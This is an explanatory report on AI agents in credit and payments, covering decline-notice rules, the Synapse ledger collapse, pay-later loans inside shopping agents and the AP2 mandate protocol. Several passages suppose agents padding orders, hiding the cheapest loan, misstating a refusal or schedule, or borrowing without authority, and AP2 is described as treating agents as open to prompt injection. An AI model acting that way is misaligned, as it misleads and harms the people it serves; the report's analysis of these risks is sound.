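The reasons a lender gives for refusing a loan must be the real ones. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses both a scoring system and human judgement must draw its reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. It can't just tell her that her score was too low. If a lender's agent summarises her bank statements as showing irregular income, and an employee refuses the loan because of that, the lender must give irregular income as the reason. If the lender asks a language model to write the explanation afterwards, the model could produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. To avoid this, the lender would need to record what the employee relied on when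 the decision was made.

If a lender evaluates a merchant's information and tells her that it would not approve a loan, it has probably treated her request for a quote as an application, in which case it must follow the rules on refusals. The CFPB's example is a mortgage, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a merchant whose agent asks 20 lenders for prices. A lender owes no notice if the applicant expressly withdraws, so an agent that withdraws applications from slow lenders could prevent the merchant from learning how they would have decided.

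### One agent, three lenders

Section 1002.9(g) covers an application that someone submits to several creditors on the applicant's behalf. Foxx's *Notice of Action Taken* gives the example of a mortgage broker who approaches several lenders. The wording also seems to cover an AI agent that does the same for a merchant.

Suppose a merchant has $600,000 of annual revenue and wants $20,000. On 1 March her agent sends complete applications to lenders A, B and C. In the first two outcomes below, A and B offer her the full amount and C refuses because her customers dispute too many charges.

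| Outcome | Who must send a decline notice? |
|---|---|
| The merchant accepts B's offer | Nobody |
| The merchant accepts neither offer | C |
| All three lenders refuse | A, B and C, separately or in one combined notice |

If she accepts B's offer, she may never find out that C refused her or why. She could try to reduce the number of disputed charges before she next needs a loan. An Indian app would at least have to name C as a lender that did not match, though it would not have to say why.

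The exemption also depends on information that C may not have. C has until 31 March to notify her, but no longer has to if she accepts B's offer on 20 March. C will know that she has accepted only if someone tells it, and section 1002.9(g) does not oblige the agent to do so, so a cautious lender would send the notice anyway.

Suppose A offers only $12,000, which is a counteroffer. If she accepts no credit from any lender, A must send a decline notice within 90 days of telling her about the counteroffer. A can avoid this second message by including its reasons for refusing $20,000 with the counteroffer.

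If all three lenders refuse, the platform or another third party can send one notice for all of them. The notice must give each lender's name and address, so a message that says only "None of our lenders could approve you" would not be enough. It must also either list each lender's reasons separately or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

A lender is not liable for a third party's mistake in the notice if it supplied the right information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. Suppose C correctly gives the disputed charges as its reason, but the platform's chatbot gives the merchant's short trading history instead. C may escape liability if it had tested the chatbot and checked samples of its notices. C would have a much weaker case if it had sent the reasons to an unknown assistant that contacted it on the merchant's behalf, so it should notify her directly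 in that situation.

The exemption also applies only if the merchant "expressly accepts or uses" the credit. If an agent accepted B's offer without her authority, it is doubtful that she accepted it, and C might still owe her a notice. Whether an agent can bind its user is still largely unsettled.

### Merchant cash advances and the 2026 changes

Merchants have these rights only if they applied for credit, and it is uncertain whether a merchant cash advance is credit. The CFPB's commentary excludes factoring, in which a company buys a business's unpaid invoices, but cash advances involve future sales instead. The providers' trade group regards them as fundamentally different from traditional credit, according to deBanked's *RBFC Response to New CFPB Small Business Lending Rules*.

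In 2023 the CFPB took the opposite view and treated advances as credit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Goodwin's *CFPB Retracts Prior Position and Equivocates on Whether Merchant Cash Advances Are* (2026) reports that the agency retreated from this position on 1 May 2026 without declaring that advances are not credit. If Celtic Bank refuses a merchant a loan, she clearly has a right to an explanation, but if YouLend refuses her an advance, she might have to persuade a court that she has the same right.

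The CFPB made this change in a rule about the data lenders must report on small-business lending. The duty now applies to lenders that make at least 1,000 loans a year, up from 100, and excludes cash advances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule* (2026) notes that the agency refused requests to exclude various point-of-sale products. Lenders must start collecting the data on 1 January 2028, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The rule amended subpart B of Regulation B and left the requirements for decline notices, which are in subpart A, unchanged.

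Consumer and civil rights groups have warned that narrower reporting will make discrimination harder to detect, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*. Their concern also applies to orchestrators, because if an agent steered merchants from one demographic group towards cash advances and others towards cheaper loans, the advances would not appear in the data.

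### Model risk guidance leaves out agents

Banks use statistical models to estimate who will repay, and a bad model can cost them money across thousands of loans. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on managing this risk. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

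The guidance still applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning credit score, but it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules because the agencies don't count them as models.

Many lending systems will combine all of these. For example, an agent might extract a merchant's income from her bank statements, ordinary code might check that she has asked for no more than $20,000, and a statistical model might then estimate her risk of default. The guidance covers only the statistical model. A bank could test that model thoroughly and still get an estimate of 8% instead of 20% because the agent misread the statements.

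The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still criticise a bank when its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many banks that lend through platforms are much smaller.

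For tools it does not cover, the guidance leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management, according to a footnote quoted in *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, a category that includes sole traders but not companies. An amending law postponed the resulting duties until 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

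### Whether existing rules are enough

Lenders' groups have recently pressed for lighter regulation. The American Bankers Association welcomed the narrower data rule, and some industry groups want Congress to repeal the law behind it. Their objection is to the cost of reporting, so it is only indirect evidence of what lenders think about AI agents.

The argument that existing rules are enough to cover agents starts from the bank's continuing responsibility. A bank must give true reasons for a refusal whether an employee, a scoring model or an agent made the decision. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left agents out of the model guidance because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and not necessarily because banks can use agents without governance. If so, a detailed rule written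 now might be out of date before banks finished complying with it.

Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI on their own. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is of little use for judging lending risk, because there was hardly any generative AI in 2021. The insurance gaps matter more, because a bank may be responsible for its platform's agent but find that neither its own policy nor the platform's covers the loss.

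The existing rules seem adequate for deciding whether the bank or the merchant should bear the consequences when the bank's partner makes a mistake, especially in India. They are much less helpful when the merchant brings her own agent. The Indian rule on biased rankings does not cover that agent, and the lender may have no contract with the company that runs it. The Indian directions, the 2023 guidance and the rules on decline notices also do not specify what proof of the agent's authority a lender should ask for.

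## Synapse: the intermediary whose records did not match the banks'

A rule that holds a bank responsible for its partner's mistakes is of limited use if nobody can work out what the mistakes were. This happened in the United States in 2024, when the software company Synapse collapsed and customers of several financial apps lost access to their savings. No AI agent was involved, but Synapse both coordinated several banks and kept the record of who owned the money in them, and an orchestrator could easily end up with both jobs.

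### How the money moved

Apps such as Yotta and Juno offered savings accounts without being banks. Synapse connected about 100 of these companies to four partner banks: American Bank, AMG National Trust, Evolve Bank & Trust and Lineage Bank. After Synapse went bankrupt, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, became its trustee. She describes the arrangement in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee’s Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024).

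Suppose a customer put $500 into one of the apps. The money went into a bank account that pooled it with many other customers' money. In such an account, a company manages its customers' money without owning it. The bank knew the account's total, but it relied on Synapse's ledger to know that $500 of it belonged to this customer.

In 2023 Synapse began moving customers to a new programme run by a subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage, and their money started to pass through more banks. CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes the banks' roles. AMG and other banks held the deposits, Evolve handled debit cards and received incoming payments, and Lineage sent outgoing transfers. A customer's wages might therefore arrive at Evolve and move to AMG, and her rent might leave through Lineage.

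For the accounts to stay correct, the banks had to settle with each other and someone had to update the customer's balance. Synapse both ordered the transfers and recorded them. It moved about $650 million out of Evolve this way over several months.

### Seven months of warning

According to the CFPB, Synapse and Evolve both knew by September 2023 that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Lineage told the trustee that in autumn 2023 it discovered Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into an account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations. Lineage moved the money to a pooled account for the customers and ended its contract with Synapse the following March.

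Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A buyer had offered $9.7 million for the business on the condition that Synapse and Evolve settle their dispute, but they did not. Synapse had stopped sending Evolve its daily ledger reports, and on 11 May it let Evolve's access to its online dashboard lapse. Evolve froze its customers' accounts the same day, and Lineage also froze accounts, leaving people unable to pay rent or receive their wages.

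Federal deposit insurance did not help them, because it pays out when a bank fails and none of these banks had failed. The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse's collapse* (2025) describes a man with about $30,100 in Yotta. Evolve told him it held 69 cents of his money.

### Why the balances could not be reconciled

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference. McWilliams wanted the banks to compare their records with each other, then with Synapse's ledger and the apps' records, and she wanted an independent auditor to check the result. She had no money to pay for this. Synapse had dismissed all its staff on 24 May, the day she was appointed, so nobody was left who knew how to read the ledger.

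Even obtaining the data was difficult. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Second Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) states that only two former engineers knew the master login for Synapse's cloud system, and neither replied to the trustee. The company hosting the ledger database then said it would end service on 30 June over unpaid bills, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee Fights to Retain Crucial Data*. The banks also had no established way to share records with each other.

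Access alone would not answer every question about the ledger. It listed customers with negative balances, and Synapse had assigned many of these customers to some banks and none to others. The ledger also seemed to show that Synapse had changed which bank was responsible for which customers in its last days of operation. In June 2024 the banks were still asking whether Synapse's lending subsidiary had made unsecured loans to app users and where the money for those loans had come from.

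### How much was missing, and from how many people

On 6 June 2024 the banks held about $180 million, but the ledger showed that customers should still have about $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million. A week later McWilliams put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million, depending on how much of the roughly $31 million in interest and rebates that some banks held belonged to customers. By December her range was $65 million to $95 million.

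McWilliams (2024) counts customers bank by bank in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Thirteenth Status Report* and gives no overall total. She says that AMG had paid out money for about 91,400 people and Lineage for 10,104. Evolve had paid 42,032 people from an older type of account. Adding these figures could count someone twice, because one customer's money might be at two banks. National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026) puts the number affected at more than 100,000.

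The older accounts had no reported shortfall, and the banks believed they had reconciled them by mid-June. But those accounts contained only about $6.5 million, so they are weak evidence of whether the banks could have reconciled the rest.

### Who the parties blame

Synapse and Evolve publicly blamed each other. Synapse's former chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, had written about a shortfall before the accounts froze. McWilliams thought further work would probably confirm that the shortfall predated the bankruptcy.

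Evolve Bank & Trust says it only processed payments for Synapse Brokerage's customers. It hired a consulting firm, Ankura, to work out how much of the money it held belonged to each customer. In its *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* (2024), Evolve concedes that this gave customers only part of the answer and asks the other banks to share their transaction data.

AMG objects that Evolve's reconciliation starts on 30 September 2023, although Evolve had worked with Synapse since 2017. The objection is serious because, if the CFPB is right that both companies knew of a large deficit that September, at least part of the problem arose before the period Ankura examined. The timing alone doesn't establish who caused the problem.

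AMG says it has no shortfall of its own. It held $110,290,040.10 when Synapse closed, which matched Synapse's final list for AMG to the cent, and an outside accounting firm found no irregularities. The match is limited evidence because Synapse decided which customers to put on AMG's list. If it listed just enough customers to account for all of AMG's cash, the shortfall would appear at another bank. Better evidence is that nearly all the apps confirmed their customers' balances and that AMG has reconciled its transfers with Lineage and American Bank.

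Lineage says that, apart from one app's account, it only processed payments. American Bank reported no shortfall and claimed that the other banks owed it about $2.3 million. McWilliams expressed no opinion on whether any bank owed customers more than it held.

### An invented reconciliation

The numbers here are fictional. Customers of three apps have $200,000 in total, of which North Bank holds $120,000 and South Bank $80,000. An intermediary keeps the only combined ledger.

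On Tuesday, customers of app Q withdraw $15,000, which North Bank pays. The intermediary should now reduce both the cash it expects at North Bank and the balances of Q's customers in its ledger, but it reduces only the expected cash, to $105,000.

| Tuesday evening | App P | App Q | App R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer balances in the intermediary's ledger | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
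| Customer balances in the apps' own records | $100,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 | $185,000 |
| Cash at the two banks | | | | $185,000 |

If North Bank checks its cash against the intermediary's figure, both are $105,000. South Bank's figures match too, so the banks could repeat this check every day without finding the error. If they compared their combined cash with the total of all customer balances, they would find a $15,000 gap on Tuesday evening, but they would not know which app it came from.

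App Q's own record would show both the gap and its source that same evening, but only if Q records withdrawals itself. If Q just displays the intermediary's balance, it will also show $60,000.

So far nobody has lost any money, because the banks hold exactly what the customers should have. The loss occurs when Q's customers withdraw money they have already received. If they take out the full $60,000 in the ledger, the banks have $125,000 left for the customers of P and R, who should have $140,000. If the shortfall is shared in proportion, those customers get about 89 cents on the dollar, even though their apps made no mistake.

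Nobody has established whether Synapse's shortfall arose this way. But its banks could have compared totals much earlier, because Evolve's deficit was known roughly seven months before the bankruptcy.

### Repayment and the end of the case

By December 2024 the banks had paid out $191 million of the $219 million they reported holding in pooled accounts in May. McWilliams stopped the reconciliation in early 2025 for lack of money. She had given the banks copies of the ledger, but *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025) says that nobody would take custody of Synapse's other data or pay to preserve it.

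When the trustee asked the court to end the case, she said that some of the banks had refused to supply data voluntarily (Chapter11Cases, *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*). She never established the exact size or source of the shortfall. On 12 November 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California dismissed the case and allowed her to destroy the remaining records (*Order Approving Dismissal of the Chapter 11 Case and Granting Related Relief*, 2025).

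Customers also got help from the CFPB, which sued Synapse in August 2025 for failing to keep adequate records. The two sides agreed on a judgment with a $1 penalty, which, as CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains, allowed the agency to compensate victims from its Civil Penalty Fund. The agency then allocated $46,248,291, between 49% and 71% of the trustee's estimated shortfall. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reports that it was uncertain whether everyone would get all their money back.

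*Consumers Say Bank Can't Escape Fintech Collapse Suit* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that in May 2026 customers were still fighting an Arkansas bank's attempt to have their proposed class action dismissed. Lineage agreed to a consent order with the FDIC in July, according to *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (PYMNTS, 2026), and has since renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust.

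### The record-keeping rule that stalled

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule for banks that hold pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. The main duties, according to RegAlert's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), would be to keep accurate records of each owner and balance, have access to them at all times and certify compliance every year. A bank could still let another company keep the records if that company met the requirements.

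The duty to keep accurate records matters more than constant access to the ledger, which would have helped Evolve when it lost the dashboard on 11 May but would not have corrected a wrong balance. In the invented example, both banks could have read the ledger all year and still believed that Q's customers had $60,000.

The FDIC withdrew three other proposals in March 2025 but did not say what it would do with this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). No final rule appears to have followed.

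### What this means for loan repayments

An orchestrator that reports payouts and repayments to a lender and a merchant would have a simpler job than Synapse had, because a merchant loan has one borrower and one balance, and the lender has its own record of what it paid out. Discrepancies are more likely in repayments than in payouts, especially if the platform collects the repayments.

The merchant in the Stripe example must pay at least $2,444 every 60 days and has already paid $1,800 from her sales. Suppose a different platform collects the money for an outside lender and uses an orchestrator to report it. If the orchestrator reports the $1,800 to the merchant but not to the lender, the lender debits $2,444 from her bank account instead of $644. If the merchant and lender both rely on the orchestrator for the balance, they have no independent way to settle the dispute.

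The lender should instead count repayments from its own bank records, and the merchant should keep her sales and bank statements. Ordinary code could compare their balances every day without going through the orchestrator. The balances would differ after the first missing report, perhaps weeks before the debit. The comparison would also expose a platform that had withheld repayments but not passed them on to the lender. A signed receipt from the orchestrator would prove what it reported, but not that the lender received the money.

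India's requirement that borrowers repay straight into the bank's account makes this easier, because the payment appears on both parties' bank statements. Wherever the loan is made, the lender and the merchant each need to store a copy of their records that they can read without the orchestrator's supplier, because a login to the supplier's dashboard may stop working when they need it.

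## Afterpay and Affirm: pay-later loans inside AI shopping agents

A lender can check loan repayments against its own bank account, but it has much less information it can verify when someone applies through an AI agent, because every message from the borrower may come through another company's software. Several lenders are trying to make such applications work for pay-later loans, which give a shopper credit for one purchase. The shopper repays in instalments, and the merchant gets its money at once. The shopper is both the borrower and the agent's principal.

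### Why a card is easier

A card suits an agent well because software can store it as a token, a reusable stand-in for the card number. If it's a credit card, the bank decided how much to lend when it issued the card. The agent only has to send the token and the total.

A pay-later lender makes a new lending decision for each purchase. According to *Agentic Commerce & BNPL* (Trofimchuk, 2026), the lender has to identify the shopper and assess the risk while she waits, before it authorises the payment. The lender also needs details of the merchant and the items, and it has to send back a payment schedule for the agent to show her, whereas a card payment has only a total.

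Suppose a shopper buys a $120 pair of running shoes in four payments of $30, due today and after two, four and six weeks. An agent that tells her "it's $30 today" is correct, but she could easily misunderstand the price.

### Buying shoes through goose

Trofimchuk leads engineering for AI shopping at Block, the payments company that owns the pay-later lender Afterpay. In February 2026 he described how Block had connected Afterpay to goose, an open-source AI agent that Block created. Afterpay and goose communicated through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard developed by Google that gives agents, merchants and payment providers a common format for orders and payments.

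Block presents this as an exploration of "technical feasibility", and Trofimchuk reports no customer trials or security tests. Because the agent and the lender were both Block's, the work gives little evidence of how Afterpay would treat an agent from a company it doesn't know.

To start a purchase, the agent reads a profile on the merchant's website. The profile lists payment handlers, which are instructions for using each payment method. The agent tells the merchant which items the shopper wants, and the merchant's system opens a checkout with a unique identifier.

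At this stage the agent sees the items, the prices and the ways to pay. It could pick more expensive shoes, add a pair of socks or never mention that the merchant accepts Afterpay. It can't add a payment method that the merchant doesn't accept. In Shopify's version for its own Shop Pay service, the list of payment methods that the merchant returns with each checkout is authoritative. Afterpay isn't involved yet, so it can't tell that an agent has left it out.

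The agent then sends the checkout identifier to Afterpay. If Afterpay approves the loan, it returns an opaque token, a code that the agent can pass on but not interpret. Afterpay still decides whether the shopper is eligible, sets the terms and handles the legally required disclosures. The agent learns the decision and the repayment schedule. It can't turn a refusal into an approval, but it could describe the schedule badly or tell the shopper that Afterpay had refused the loan when it hadn't.

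The agent could distort the application, for example by describing $120 of gift cards as shoes, if it supplies the list of items itself, but not if Afterpay uses the identifier to fetch the list from the merchant. Trofimchuk doesn't specify where Afterpay gets the list or explain how it identifies the shopper. A login alone wouldn't show that she had asked for a loan.

After the shopper confirms the order, the agent gives the token to the merchant. The merchant's system then contacts Afterpay directly to collect the money, and Afterpay finalises the debt only after this request. This direct contact lets the two companies compare figures without relying on the agent. If the agent added a $40 shirt after Afterpay approved $120, the merchant would ask for $160, and Afterpay could refuse.

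Trofimchuk says the sequence prevents replay attacks, in which someone reuses a message that was valid the first time. A token issued for one checkout should not work at another. But an agent could still open a second checkout and get a second token, which would leave the shopper with two purchases and two loans.

The merchant also needs to know that the shopper confirmed the purchase. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires her to complete it by hand on a trusted screen, unless the companies support signed mandates, which record in advance what an agent may buy. The screen can be trusted only if an agent controlling her browser can't press the button itself.

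A merchant loan could use part of this design. A lender could approve $20,000, return a token and release the money only when the owner confirms on the lender's own page. But Afterpay knows what it is paying for and sends the money to the shop, while a general business loan isn't tied to a checkout and the borrower receives cash. The token could fix the amount and the recipient, but it couldn't control what the merchant's agent later bought with the money.

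### Affirm's deals with Stripe and Google

Affirm is a US pay-later lender. In the ordinary checkout described in Affirm's *Getting Started Documentation*, the merchant sends the order to Affirm and the shopper applies in a pop-up or on Affirm's website. The merchant then authorises the transaction and captures the money, much as in Block's version. The main difference inside an AI assistant is that the company running the assistant decides at least some of what the shopper sees while she considers the loan, whereas Affirm decides this in its ordinary checkout.

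In March 2026, Affirm (2026) announced that it would soon support Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens. These let an agent start a purchase with the shopper's permission and preferred payment method, without seeing her account details. Without leaving the AI assistant, she selects Affirm, goes through Affirm's eligibility check, chooses a plan and completes the purchase. Stripe then processes the payment between Affirm and the merchant. An application such as ChatGPT can pass these tokens to merchants through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, another open standard, according to Stripe's *Integrate the Agentic Commerce Protocol*.

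Stripe's head of payments, Kevin Miller, has explained the reasoning behind the tokens. Payment systems have usually treated possession of a card number as a sign that the buyer can be trusted, but with agents, he wrote in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), trust "has to be explicitly granted, scoped, and enforced in code". Code can enforce a $120 limit at one shop, but it can't verify that the shopper understood she was borrowing the money.

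Affirm's arrangement with Google followed in May. Affirm (2026) announced that shoppers who check out with Google Pay in the Gemini app or Google Search had begun to see Affirm as an option. Affirm checks their eligibility in real time, and they see the full cost, payment schedule and end date before they commit.

Affirm may not be the lender of record in either case. Its March announcement attributes the payment options to "lending partners" and refers to a separate web page instead of naming them, though it mentions a subsidiary, Affirm Loan Services, that makes or arranges loans in California. An assistant that tells a shopper "Affirm is lending you the money" could be wrong, just as a Stripe Capital chatbot could be wrong about the bank.

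The merchant has little reason to check the agent's authority. Once Affirm approves a payment, it takes on the full fraud risk and pays the merchant up front, according to Adyen's merchant guide, *Affirm*. If an agent borrowed without the shopper's permission and Affirm treated that as fraud, the merchant would normally keep its money. Affirm has a much stronger reason to check, but it has to do so through a conversation in another company's interface.

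Klarna, a Swedish pay-later company, has made a similar arrangement with Stripe. The Paypers reports that it applies at first to US merchants that already offer Klarna through Stripe, and only when the shopping agent allows pay-later options at checkout. Klarna has also joined UCP, according to American Banker's *Klarna joins Google's AI protocol; Payoneer expands footprint*.

### A common format for instalments

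If every lender described its loans differently, an agent would have to interpret each one and would sometimes get them wrong. Affirm has published for feedback an early version of pay-later extensions to UCP, which add fields to the standard checkout message. Affirm says the extensions are meant to build in transparency and clear terms. To match what Affirm promises shoppers in Google Pay, the extensions would need to include at least the full cost, the payment schedule and the end date.

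Affirm developed this draft on its own, and it is not an official part of the protocol. Anyone can write an extension if they publish it under a web domain they control, and UCP's own example of a company-made extension is an instalment plan. The domain rule stops an impostor from publishing an extension in Affirm's name, but in the specification's words it proves "provenance, not trust". A dishonest lender could publish a valid extension under its own domain, and the agent's company would still have to decide whether to rely on it.

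An extension also takes effect only if the merchant and the agent's company both support it, so a company that doesn't want to show the total cost can choose not to adopt it.

Even where everyone adopts it, the software can check only the messages. UCP requires the agent's company to validate each message against the agreed format, so ordinary code could reject a loan offer with no total cost. But that check happens before the agent says anything to the shopper, so the agent could receive a complete and correct offer and still tell her only that the shoes are "$30 today".

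Block suggests a partial remedy called MCP Apps, which put visual components inside the chat. The lender could supply a fixed timeline of the payments, and the shopper could open the detailed terms without the language model writing new text. This is close to the chatbot design suggested earlier for Stripe Capital. The agent would still decide when to display the component and what to show next to it.

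### The lender's terms on someone else's screen

An agent can therefore influence which loan a shopper takes without changing any loan's terms. Suppose she wants a $600 armchair and could pay for it in any of these ways. The figures are invented, but the interest rate is within the 0% to 36% range that Affirm advertises.

| Way to pay | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card | $600 now | $600 |
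| Interest-free loan | 4 of $150 over six weeks | $600 |
| Loan at 24% APR | 12 monthly payments of $56.74 | about $681 |

If the agent shows her only the loan at 24%, she may pay $81 more than she needed to. The lender could display that loan's cost, schedule and end date correctly without knowing that she never saw the interest-free loan. The longer loan may still be right for her if she can't spare $150 every two weeks, but she needs to see both loans to judge that.

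According to The Paypers, AI shopping agents have typically defaulted to a stored card, which excluded pay-later loans from their automatic purchases. Lenders are trying to get into these systems "before the defaults get set", in the words of PYMNTS's *BNPL Providers Aim to Stay in the Checkout*.

The merchant may not control the choice either. In an older version of its developer guidance, Google told merchants that they could switch off all pay-later options in Google Pay but could not select which providers or terms appeared. Stripe gives merchants more control in its ordinary checkout. One of its managers explained at the company's conference session *Checkout, BNPL, and agentic commerce* that merchants can choose when Affirm appears or let Stripe decide, using machine learning to predict which customers are likely to use it. Some of those customers would be better off paying by debit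 card.

The timing of a pay-later offer can affect the purchase as well as the loan. Trofimchuk thinks these loans are most valuable while people are still looking at products, because shoppers can then take the payment plan into account from the start. At the Stripe session, Affirm's product head, Vishal Kapoor, also advised merchants to advertise the lowest payment as early as possible. A shopper who sees the full schedule early can budget better, but if she sees only "$57 a month", she may start looking at more expensive armchairs.

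Kapoor said that the average order on SeatGeek, a ticket seller, was twice as large when it offered Affirm, and that joint A/B tests (which show different versions of a page to different customers) supported this. Larger orders explain why merchants like the product, but the figure doesn't measure whether shoppers were glad to have spent more.

An Indian platform working with several lenders would have to show a borrower every matching digital loan offer. Neither of Affirm's announcements describes such a duty for the AI assistants that will offer its loans.

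### Will agents favour the clearer loan?

Affirm argues that agents will help borrowers by exposing bad terms. Kapoor reasons that an agent can easily work out what a fixed loan will cost over six months, while the cost of a credit card balance depends on how fast the shopper pays it off. He therefore expects agents to show the fixed loan earlier. Affirm's chief executive, Max Levchin, also predicts in PYMNTS's *Affirm CEO Expects AI Shopping Agents to Favor Interest-Free Installments* that agents comparing ways to pay could steer people towards loans without interest.

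Kapoor is right that the cost of a fixed loan is easier to calculate, but he compares it with the cost of carrying a balance on a credit card. A card usually costs nothing if the holder pays it off every month, and an agent could calculate that just as easily.

Levchin's prediction would mean a large change for his own company, Affirm. In the quarter that PYMNTS reported, loans with interest made up 72% of the value of purchases through Affirm, and interest-free plans made up the other 28%. If agents chose the cheapest credit, Affirm might have to rely more on merchant fees.

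An interest-free loan also isn't necessarily the best deal. Kapoor said thousands of merchants had subsidised interest-free loans during an Affirm promotion, and that merchants can use these loans instead of cutting prices. If the shop would have taken $30 off the armchair for a buyer who paid at once, the interest-free loan costs the shopper $30. An agent that compares only interest rates would miss that cost.

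Each man works for a company that gains if people believe his claim, and neither supports it with data on which loans agents choose. Kapoor's sales figures aren't about agents. The experiments with sponsored flights and predatory loans described earlier are discouraging, but they were simulations with no live pay-later service. Real agents do default to a stored card, which suggests that which payment methods their developers have connected matters more, so far, than how clear the terms are.

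The claim is most plausible when the agent's company earns nothing from the loan and the shopper asks for the total cost. Affirm and Stripe have published no figures on what AI platforms will earn from these loans. A commission would give the platform the same reason to steer the shopper as in the invented merchant loan. Merchants and lenders already have reasons to want the agent to mention credit. Stripe's head of payments expects the Affirm integration to help businesses "drive conversion", meaning turn more visitors into buyers.

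### What consumers say they would allow

PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit* reports a survey of 2,304 US consumers conducted between 24 August and 2 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 63% would let an AI agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let one complete and submit an application, even if they gave the final approval themselves. Among Generation Z, 63% would let an agent submit the application, compared with 30% of baby boomers and older people.

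PYMNTS Intelligence produced the report with Thredd, which processes card payments for financial apps and stands to gain if those apps adopt AI. The survey asked people what they would allow, which may differ from what they do when an assistant offers to save them time. It covered consumers, so it is only a rough guide to what a shop owner would allow for a $20,000 loan.

The gap between the two answers suggests that people see submitting the application as riskier than comparing offers. Submitting creates a debt, but it is also easier to protect, because a lender can require the borrower to confirm on the lender's own page. Comparison has no such check, and if an agent leaves out the best offer, the borrower has already lost the chance to choose it by the time she confirms.

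Most respondents did want some protection at that earlier stage, with 79% saying it was very important or essential that the agent explain in plain language why it chose an offer. An explanation would help only if it gave the real reasons and covered the offers the agent rejected. A list of every offer with its total cost would be easier to check.

Some of the companies moving into this comparison stage sell their own credit. Experian, the credit bureau, began offering credit cards inside ChatGPT on 27 August, after adding personal loans, according to PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit* (2026). Synchrony, a lender, plans to offer its own promotional financing there. A shopper who asks ChatGPT to compare loans may therefore get her answer from a tool owned by one of the lenders.

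## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed limits on what an agent may buy

In the pay-later designs from Block and Affirm, the shopper is present to confirm the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases that an agent makes after its user has left. The user first signs a mandate, which records what the agent may buy, and the companies that receive the agent's order check the order against the mandate. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 can run as an extension of UCP, the shopping protocol that Block used to connect Afterpay to goose.

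AP2's *Core Concepts* describes an earlier design in which the mandate for an absent user included the agent's everyday-language summary of the user's request. Ordinary code can't reliably check an order against such a summary. Version 0.2 instead uses constraints, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted sellers.

### Five roles, and one screen without a language model

AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. It calls the seller "the merchant", so when a merchant orders stock, she is the user and her supplier is "the merchant".

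| Role | What it does | What it must check |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order and completes the purchase | That it isn't reusing a mandate |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandate on a screen and asks for her consent | That she has approved it |
| Seller | Signs the final order and supplies the goods | The checkout mandate |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods, as a digital wallet does | The payment mandate |
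| Payment processor | Takes the payment for the seller | That the payment belongs to this order |

The trusted surface is the only role that must never involve a language model. If a model ran the consent screen, an outsider's text could change what the user saw just before signing. AP2 is designed for a shopping agent that uses a language model, and it allows the other three roles to use one, but all checks must run in deterministic code. A supplier could use a chatbot to discuss an order, for example, but not to decide whether a mandate covers it.

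AP2 is this strict because it treats every agent as a potential attacker, even one that belongs to an honest user. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It therefore aims to limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

These rules separate pieces of software, but not necessarily companies, so one company may play several or all of the five roles. It can put the agent and the consent screen in the same app and sign the mandate with its own key, provided that the agent can't reach the key. The seller then has to trust that company's assurance that the user consented. Alternatively, an outside issuer can give the user a digital credential that she uses to approve mandates for any agent.

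If a platform ran both the agent and the consent screen for a merchant, AP2 would help protect the merchant against a deceived language model, but much less against the platform itself, which could design the screen to favour its own partners.

### What the mandates contain

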